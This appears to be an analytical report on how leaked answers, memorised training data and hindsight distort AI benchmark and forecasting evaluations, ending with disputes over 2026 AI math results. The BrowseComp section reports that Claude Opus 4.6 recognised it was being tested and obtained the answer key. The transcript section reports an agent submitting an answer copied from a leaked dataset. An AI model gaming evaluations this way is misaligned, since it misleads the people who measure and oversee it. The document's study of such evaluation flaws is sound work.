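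For example, suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions closed-book and 75 with search. Search gives it 40 new correct answers, but misleads it on 5 questions that it had answered correctly before. Of the 40 new answers, it copied 10 from leaked pages, found 15 by looking up names it half remembered, and worked out 15 from evidence it discovered. The difference between the scores is

10 + 15 + 15 − 5 = 35,

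which is more than twice the 15 answers that came from research alone. Looking up a half-remembered name is a perfectly good way to answer a question if the name came from general reading. If it came from the benchmark's answer key, it is a leak, and the subtraction can't tell the two apart.

*LiveBrowseComp* gives some evidence that models search this way. For every model whose searches it traced, more than half of the queries relied on key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. Some of those queries may have come from sensible inference and not from memory, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often models relied on memory.

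The same study then removed all the documents that supported the correct answers from a fixed collection and let the models search the rest. On average they answered 6.2 per cent of the questions, compared with 26.1 per cent closed-book. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent, so subtracting its closed-book score from its score with search would put the contribution of search at minus 36.5 points. The models' weights were the same in both runs, so the fruitless searches must have led the models away from answers they could otherwise have given.

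This result also affects how to interpret a drop in score after an evaluator blocks some sites. The model may still have memorised the answers it no longer gives, but fail to give them because its searches found nothing to confirm them.

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model it tested answered fewer than 2 per cent of them closed-book, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort on both benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the new questions are just harder. But this protection is short-lived. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, the month *LiveBrowseComp* appeared, so that model may have learned some of those facts in training.

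### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier. An improved check had found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways when it worked as a team of agents. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

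At least one leak was deliberate. The model suspected it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. A blocklist is a poor defence against this, because a model that knows which test it is taking can look for the key. If the model recognised BrowseComp from its training data, memory contributed to the leak even though the answers came from the web.

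The model may well have answered those eight questions in the second run through honest research, since at its usual success rate it would have solved nine or ten of any 11 questions. But it may also have used a leak that the new blocklist missed, or remembered the answers from training. The answers could have been in its training data, which ran to May 2025, because OpenAI published BrowseComp that April. A closed-book run on the eight questions would have helped test for this, because if the model had failed all of them without search, it would be less likely to have memorised the answers.

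Anthropic made a similar correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check again flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent test, but this time only five answers were still correct once the leaks were gone. Sonnet would have solved about nine at its usual rate. The leaks may have mattered more to the weaker model, or its 11 questions may have been unusually hard.

The corrected scores also depend on how Anthropic treated the flagged answers. In the multi-agent tests, it gave the models a second try. In the single-agent tests, it marked the newly discovered cases wrong, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet. Marking all 11 of Opus's multi-agent cases wrong would have lowered its multi-agent score to about 85.9. A second try tests whether a model can answer without the known leak, while marking the answer wrong penalises the model for using it.

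### What a transcript can show

A transcript records an agent's queries, the pages it opened and often its written reasoning, so it can provide direct evidence that the agent used a leak. In one of Han and colleagues' transcripts, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted the copied answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* compared the agent's provisional answers just before and after it retrieved a leaked one. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 89.7 per cent across 39 such retrievals. The rise is exaggerated because the study counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer, but it is hard to explain without some copying.

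Retrieving a suspicious page is much weaker evidence. On two of the study's six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where its search results included an address associated with the benchmark. The study also reports that leaks raised scores by up to 4 per cent on 149 HLE questions. That figure seems to come from comparing the full set with the questions for which no suspicious address came up, and those questions may have been harder. The agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added 2 percentage points at most.

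Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so it didn't need the leaked page for most of those 60. It may have learned enough medicine to answer them, or its training data may have included the questions, since MedQA dates from 2021. We couldn't tell which from its transcripts, even if Google published them in full.

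As a second check on its HLE blocklist, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from Opus 4.6's run with search and flag any in which the answer seemed to come from a page discussing the exam. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. This check can miss a page that reproduces a question without mentioning HLE, and staff may not read the transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 doesn't flag.

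Anthropic has acknowledged missing some cases, including three on HLE that a better check later found. Correcting for these lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent. When Anthropic corrected the single-agent BrowseComp results for Opus 4.6, it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the other published scores may still reflect leaked answers. The system card for Claude Opus 5 has separate blocklists for HLE and BrowseComp.

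*Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes formal models of how an environment behaves, with help from a web-search agent. Its developers compared everything that agent retrieved with the reference solutions for 50 tasks and found no shared sequence of ten tokens. This makes word-for-word copying from the web unlikely, but the check would miss a solution that used different variable names or one that the underlying model recalled from training.

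## Forecasts of past events: hiding the date does not remove hindsight

Blocking a list of pages known to carry the answers doesn't work for forecasting tests, because almost any news story, encyclopedia entry or price chart published after an event may reveal its outcome. The evaluator has to keep everything written after a certain date out of the model's searches, but the model may already have seen much of it in training.

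The cleanest test uses events that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), for example, evaluates models' estimates of economic indicators before the official figures come out. But many questions take months or years to resolve, so researchers often run a backtest instead, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). In a backtest, researchers pick a past date, give the system only information from before it, and ask about events that have happened since. Economists also backtest because studies of share prices or recessions need many years of data, and a model's training usually covers all but the last few months.

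Sometimes the choice of questions gives the answer away. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If that question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the evaluator couldn't yet have scored a yes. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10 per cent in another. Controlling the model's searches or its memory doesn't fix the flaw, so the evaluator has to drop the question.

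### Searches limited by date

Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo let users restrict results to a chosen period, and many backtests rely on this filter. Paleka and colleagues collected examples of it failing. In one, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the period from January to September that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. Site owners often update a page without changing its date.

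The ranking of search results can also leak information, even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 ranked pages about US politics highly, although the date had no strong political association until 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues suspect that later events shaped these rankings. They can't prove it, but the suspicion is reasonable because Google ranks old pages with its current algorithm.

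El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each, using searches limited to pages dated no later than the day the question opened. A language model then scored how much each page revealed about later events. Google returned at least one page that gave the answer for 41 per cent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55 per cent. Including pages with strong but incomplete clues raises the figures to 71 and 81 per cent. The model's scores matched human judgements on about three quarters of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were small.

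Some leaks came from text around the article. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned an article from 2016, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another leak came from what a page left out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which strongly suggested that none had broken out before 2024.

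El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of the leaks by giving a model different sets of pages and comparing its Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. The leak-free pages hardly helped, but a researcher who hadn't checked for leaks might have attributed the 0.108 to good research by the model.

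An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect, because the researchers used only questions for which Google had returned the answer and gave the model only the pages that leaked it. In a real search, those pages would have been mixed in with dozens of clean ones.

Better filters reduce the problem considerably. *OracleProto* (2026), a system for testing forecasters, removes search results that refer to later events, and an audit of 10,000 of the remaining results found leaks in 1.37 per cent. But a model may read many results for each question. If leaks occurred independently, a model that read 50 would have about an even chance of seeing at least one.

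El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the events. Even a perfect archive controls only what the model reads during the test. Their forecasting experiment used only questions from 2025 because those were newer than the model's training cutoff. For older events, the evaluator also has to account for what the model may remember from pretraining.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

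The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "use only data from before 2010". Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They first checked what the model remembered by asking it for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on each trading day since 1990, with no other information. Its average error was 0.61 per cent for dates before the cutoff and 16.87 per cent for dates after it.

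They then told the model to use no knowledge from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. An answer counted as correct if it put growth on the right side of 2.5 per cent. When the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model, accuracy was 97.6 per cent for the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 per cent for the later ones. For the few quarters after the model's real cutoff, it was 40 per cent.

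The position of the instruction made a big difference, which the paper's summary of its results leaves out. When the researchers repeated it in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69 per cent of the other 13. The model had at least partly followed the instruction, but it may have been imitating a forecaster from 2010 while still using its memory of what happened.

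Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let θ be the model's actual weights, and θₜ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date t. The researcher wants to know how a model with weights θₜ would answer a question Q, but can observe only how the model with weights θ answers Q together with an instruction P. The instruction changes the input but not the weights, so a correct answer could come from skill or from recall, and a wrong one could be a real mistake or a deliberate one. They conclude that the answers contain no information about what the model with weights θₜ would have said.

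I̶n practice that is too strong.

The conclusion holds only if we assume nothing about how models behave, and the researchers themselves sensibly treat 98 per cent accuracy as a sign of recall. But a lower score from a model told to ignore what it remembers still can't show that it did so.

### Masking names and dates

If an evaluator can't reliably stop a model from using what it learned about a company in pretraining, they can try to hide which company the text is about. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated buying after good news and selling after bad. They then replaced the names of the company and its products with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test.

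For headlines from the period covered by the model's training, masking raised returns. We would expect it to lower them, because it should stop the model from recalling how the shares moved next. Returns rose with two separate collections of headlines, and the effect was particularly strong for larger companies.

Glasserman and Lin explain this with a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. If a model has memorised that the results were poor, it will label the headline bad news and the simulated trader will profit, which they call look-ahead bias. If it has memorised only that Google did well in 2019, it will label the headline good news and the trader will lose money, which they call the distraction effect. Since look-ahead bias can only raise returns, they infer that distraction must have lowered returns by more than look-ahead bias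 raised them.

The result doesn't show that look-ahead bias was small, because masking removes both effects and the returns show only the net change. If look-ahead had added 3 percentage points to the return and distraction had taken away 5, masking would raise it by 2. It would do the same if look-ahead had added nothing and distraction had taken away 2. The masking was also incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the Xbox game Halo Infinite.

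Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a more thorough method on earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. They removed names, numbers, places and dates from the chief executives' opening statements. GPT-4o still identified a statement by the furniture company Ethan Allen and gave the correct quarter, although the remaining text was mostly general talk of production delays, a large order and a change in tax law. The table gives GPT-4o's results for three well-known companies and for others grouped by market value.

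| Masked earnings calls | Correct company | Correct year | Correct quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Amazon | 85% | 31% | 4% |
| Large companies | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium companies | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small companies | 31% | 33% | 6% |

Masking failed to hide the companies, but it usually hid the quarter, except for Apple. A model that identifies Microsoft but not the date can't recall how the shares moved the following day. It may still have learned that Microsoft did well over the decade, which could help or mislead it.

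Masking worked better on headlines. GPT-4o named the company 70 per cent of the time when given a month of masked headlines about one of seven leading technology companies, but only 7.5 per cent of the time when given a single headline about a company in the largest tenth by market value. Always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0 per cent, according to a table by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, so the model had hardly any advantage over that strategy. They point out that the model's score was five times the rate of random guessing.

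Recognising a company also doesn't prove that the model has seen the text. In the monthly test, GPT-4o named the company for 21 per cent of the groups of headlines from before its cutoff and 29 per cent of those from after it. The later sample was small and may have contained easier companies. But if the cutoff is accurate, the model can't have memorised those later headlines, so it must have recognised the companies from general knowledge.

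A model's failure to recognise a company is weak evidence that its forecast is free of hindsight. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a procedure that accepts a masked text if a language model can't identify the company or the date from it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that a model might fail to name the company and still use information from its training data about the industry or the state of the economy at the time.

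*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, masks company names and dates separately and together, so researchers can measure the effect of each and any interaction between them. It keeps the real figures for returns and volatility because the agents need something to trade on. A model might still recognise an unusual pattern in those figures, such as the crash of March 2020.

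### Models trained only on older text

The remaining option is to build a model that has never seen later text, which would supply the missing θₜ. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with one model in each series for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first models on 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000, then continued the training year by year with newer text.

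They used the models to predict the next day's share returns from financial news between 2008 and 2023. Portfolios based on ChronoBERT had about the same Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, as portfolios based on Llama 3.1, a much larger model from Meta whose training data included text from that period. They concluded that hindsight gave Llama little advantage in this task. The comparison would be misleading if ChronoBERT were better suited to the task and this offset Llama's hindsight.

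This seems to conflict with the near-perfect recall that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found, but He and colleagues used the models for a different task. They had each model turn headlines into lists of numbers, called embeddings, rather than make forecasts. They then fitted a statistical model that related the embeddings to returns in earlier months. The statistical model relies on recurring patterns, so it probably couldn't make much use of a language model's memory of what one share did on one day. Embeddings aren't entirely safe, however, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues could partly predict past inflation and unemployment from embeddings of sentences that left out the figures.

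Training a new model for each date takes a lot of work, and the limited text available makes the models weaker. They also need further training to follow instructions, and this can introduce newer knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the same date limit to that stage. Its 1999 model learned to follow instructions only from text available by 1999.

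A larger model called talkie shows how hard it is to enforce such a limit. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that an earlier, smaller version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

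Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a modern document. An old book may be available only in a later edition, with a new introduction or footnotes. Scanning old pages can also introduce later knowledge, because text-recognition systems that use language models sometimes insert modern facts.

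Later training also exposed talkie to modern influence. The developers avoided ready-made chat data and wrote exercises based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version wrote in the style of modern web lists. This shows that the training affected its style, but we don't know how many modern facts it also learned.

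According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), an answer from the language model talkie expresses doubt that there will be a second world war. An evaluator who relied on that answer would wrongly conclude that the model's training data contained no text about the war.

### Questions newer than the training cutoff

Training cutoffs aren't precise enough to rule out memorisation. Most evaluators use commercial models and can't control the training data, so they often assume that a model can't have memorised the answer to a question newer than its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and that some cutoffs may cover only pretraining.

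They tested the same version of GPT-4o that Lopez-Lira and colleagues used. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it responded that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month later than the official cutoff, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model had memorised the date, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the day.

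Lopez-Lira and colleagues say there is no evidence that later training extends a model's knowledge, and the sharp rise in the model's errors after October 2023 suggests that it had been trained on little newer text. One result is less clear-cut. When they showed the model undated sets of front-page Wall Street Journal headlines from after the cutoff, it named the exact day 7.9 per cent of the time. Random guesses among several hundred days would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, although they describe the results for this period as essentially random guessing. The headlines may have mentioned elections or other scheduled events, or the model may have been trained on some text from just after the cutoff.

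A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) cites a 2024 study which found that this is typical. The model may then do badly on questions from just before the cutoff, which makes any change in its performance at the cutoff harder to see. The release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't change the weights afterwards, although a system prompt can still add newer facts.

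A model's training data may also include people's forecasts of events that happened after the data ends. For example, people had been discussing on forecasting websites since May 2023 whether an AI system would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained only on text from before 2024 couldn't have seen the result but could have learned what human forecasters expected. If its forecasts are as accurate as theirs, it may only have copied them.

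*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses the rule more carefully. It tests how well models infer people's ethnicity from their names, and finds that they do just as well for voters who first registered after the cutoff as for those who registered before it. This is good evidence that the models weren't reciting the later voters' registration records. They may still have learned in pretraining which names are common in which groups, but the study is meant to use that knowledge.

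Evaluators often have few questions from after the cutoff, so similar scores before and after it may mean very little. Suppose a model gets 10 of 17 new questions right, or 59 per cent, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. If it scored 75 per cent on the older questions, memory could easily have helped it a good deal there without the test detecting this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the newer questions the main test if there are enough of them, and otherwise not using them to check the older results.

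### The same papers with two kinds of question

Even with many questions, the result can depend on how the evaluator writes them. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) tested eight models with different cutoffs on 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. A language model wrote the questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. On average, the models did 2.2 percentage points better on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

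This would suggest that there was no contamination if a fall after the cutoff were a reliable sign of it. But the researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from abstracts in the same collection. All three models they tested on these questions did slightly worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. Some of these falls are small enough to be due to chance, but the direction was consistent when a language model graded the answers.

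The same thing happened with programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that records when each problem came out. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on the newer ones. On questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced the fall in accuracy on newer questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4 went from doing slightly worse on newer questions to doing better. Rewording a question can't remove the original from a model's training data, so the lack of a fall doesn't show that the model never saw the original.

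They looked for an explanation in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question about each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each document affected a particular answer. The source paper came first for 77.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 per cent of the reasoning questions. They take this as a sign that the original wording triggers recall. The gap may partly reflect the method, since a question copied from an abstract shares most of its words with the source paper, which could rank highly for that reason alone.

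A fall after the cutoff is therefore some evidence that the model benefited from older text, provided that the newer questions aren't harder. But it doesn't show whether the model memorised the answers or was just more familiar with the subject. The absence of a fall is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised nothing, it may have failed to recognise a reworded question, or the newer questions may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that easier questions may explain why some of their models improved, because the growing number of papers posted online may include more trivial ones.

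## Three disputed discoveries of 2026 and researchers' unpublished drafts

A model could have memorised the answer to a research problem that is thought to be unsolved, because someone may already have published the answer in a journal that few people read, or written it in a draft shared only with a few colleagues and a chatbot.

People easily overlook published answers. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website tracks the hundreds of problems Erdős posed, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the ten problems.

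That mistake was easy to correct because anyone could read the papers. Reproducing a published argument without naming the source is harder to notice. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), researchers tried Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open and reported results on 13. Eight of the 13 already had published solutions. The other five solutions seemed new, but the researchers warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reuses an argument from its training data and nobody recognises it.

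A good literature search can catch borrowing from published work but not from unpublished drafts. In 2026, researchers raised the possibility that three discoveries announced by AI companies had borrowed from such drafts. In each case, the researchers had shared related unpublished work with the company's chatbot or coding tool.

### From a conversation to the model's weights

Researchers use chatbots to test ideas and check proofs long before they publish. Whether a company may train on these conversations depends partly on the type of account. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

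A company may first de-identify the conversations, which removes personal details but can leave the ideas in place. According to The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem*, OpenAI's exact process isn't publicly clear.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks what companies mean when they say they use data to improve a model's performance. They might train the model to predict the text of conversations. They might use only people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, to train a system that scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Or they might find subjects the model handles badly and write new exercises about them. Only the first method would train the model on the draft's own words, although a scoring system could also learn to favour the draft's strategy.

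A single draft would be a tiny part of the training data, so a model would be unlikely to recall it word for word. Such recall usually requires repetition, but a long project can provide that, because researchers repeatedly paste in the same lemmas in slightly different versions.

A large research system can also make use of a very faint memory. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on a half-remembered idea. If 10,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

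1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

If the agents can check one another's ideas, one such hit may be enough. The same calculation applies to an idea that an agent has by skill or luck, so we can't tell from the size of a run which of these produced the result.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Under its official version, a mathematician can solve the problem by proving any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, and they let the mathematician choose a smooth outside force.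 The simpler Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and many mathematicians regarded a blowup in these equations as a step towards solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis. Most specialists were using computer simulations to find a blowup, but he worked analytically. By 2023, he and his former adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular outside force. They built the flow from an infinite sequence of layers that each needed only a smooth force. But the combined force wasn't smooth, so the method didn't meet the prize's conditions.

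Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked for almost a year to remove this obstacle, with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. By 22 August they had a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and had verified it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

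OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and on 1 September it set agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents used an internal model that had been in training since 28 August, and they could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, statements A and B went to separate groups of agents from statements C and D.

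Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours finding a blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof of statements C and D. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

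Buckmaster announced the Euler result shortly before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next morning. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had seen or been trained on the Codex sessions, which contained all the pair's drafts. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

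We can't infer much from Buckmaster's uncertainty about whether OpenAI trained on his drafts. Customers can see what they type into Codex but not what the company does with it afterwards, so he would be equally unsure in either case.

In its announcement, OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

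The second statement is much stronger but narrower. It covers the period since about 9 July, which includes the August breakthrough and probably the most valuable drafts. It doesn't cover the earlier months or mention any prompts by Alpöge. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year, so the older drafts may have contained little that a model could use. They could still have shown which approach the pair had chosen and what they had already tried.

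| Leak channel | Status | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work | Open | OpenAI, which gave the agents a cached internet |
| The pair's results on the public web | Closed until 7 September, after the proof was complete | Both sides' dates |
| The pair's Codex sessions, looked up during the run | Closed | OpenAI alone |
| Training on Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months | Closed | OpenAI alone, in Smithsonian Magazine |
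| Training on older prompts, or on Alpöge's | Open, though "unlikely" | OpenAI |
| The rumour | Open | OpenAI |
| Knowledge of the pair's method among staff who steered the run | Closed | OpenAI alone |

### Comparing the proofs

OpenAI argues against borrowing mainly on the grounds that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. This is fairly persuasive for the Euler equations, because the pair's proof needs an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't. The agents can't have copied the whole result from drafts that didn't contain it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said its model solved the Euler problem by "totally different means".

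For Navier–Stokes, the same article reports that OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to the pair's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Both accounts could be right, since two proofs can follow the same general plan but differ in their details.

Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether the drafts helped OpenAI's model. Both groups relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, so we would expect their proofs to have something in common even if the model had never seen the drafts. A draft can also help without any recognisable part of it appearing in the final proof. For example, the agents might learn from it that one way of smoothing the force works, and could then fill in the details differently.

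Better evidence would be a peculiarity that appeared in both the drafts and OpenAI's proof but in no published paper, such as a needless step or an odd choice of constants. Coincidence would then be hard to believe. The typing error that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from a coding test was evidence of this kind. AI-generated proofs are hard to read, and Buckmaster himself called one of the pair's papers "AI slop", so it would be difficult to find such a detail by comparing OpenAI's proof with the pair's old drafts.

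It has also become less clear which proof to compare with the pair's work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, one may resemble the pair's work more than the other.

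Bubeck also said that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. That answers the charge that staff fed the agents stolen ideas, but it doesn't cover training.

### What a rumour gives away

A rumour that contains no mathematics can still help someone solve a problem. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone to set agents searching for it. A company that hears AI has solved a famous problem learns that the problem is probably within reach and worth a lot of computing power. Altman has said that OpenAI launched the effort after hearing such a rumour: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

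According to OpenAI, the rumour was only that two of the prize problems had been solved, and OpenAI responded by trying every variant of all the open ones. We would expect this if OpenAI didn't know which problems the rumour was about.

But according to the same account, when OpenAI contacted the pair after finishing on 6 September, it believed "from the rumor" that they had solved Navier–Stokes. Its staff must therefore have connected the rumour with that problem by then, though OpenAI doesn't say when. Staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes during those days. OpenAI attributes the move to the Euler result, which would have been reason enough.

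A more detailed rumour could have revealed much more. The word "forced" alone would have ruled out statements A and B and pointed a specialist to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. No published evidence shows that OpenAI heard anything so specific.

The rumour also helps to explain why OpenAI solved a 90-year-old problem three weeks after two of its users had made a breakthrough on a closely related one, which looks suspicious. If the rumour prompted OpenAI to start when it did, the results would have come close together even if its model had learned nothing from the drafts.

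### Thom's conversations about non-sofic groups

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had settled ten mathematical problems, one of them by constructing the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate its operations as closely as we like. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic.

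Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck, they had worked on the "expander matching problem" and on extensions of Thom's earlier work with Gábor Kun. Soon after the announcement, Thom emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke, Bubeck's colleague, to ask whether the conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could see them while it worked on the problem.

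An OpenAI researcher told Thom "that did not happen". Thom later complained publicly that the reply was misleading because it didn't make clear whether the company had trained on his conversations. OpenAI had not publicly responded when The Indian Express reported the dispute in September.

| Leak channel | Status | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Thom and Kun's published work, through training | Open | Their papers were public |
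| Thom's conversations, looked up during the run | Closed, on the most natural reading of the reply | An OpenAI researcher, as Thom reports |
| Thom's conversations, through training | Unknown | Thom says the reply left this unclear |
| Web search during the run | Unknown | No statement either way |
| Hints from staff | Unknown | No statement either way |

Thom's complaint about the reply is reasonable, because he had asked two questions and its single "that" could refer to either or both. If OpenAI meant that it hadn't trained on the conversations, it could easily have said so.

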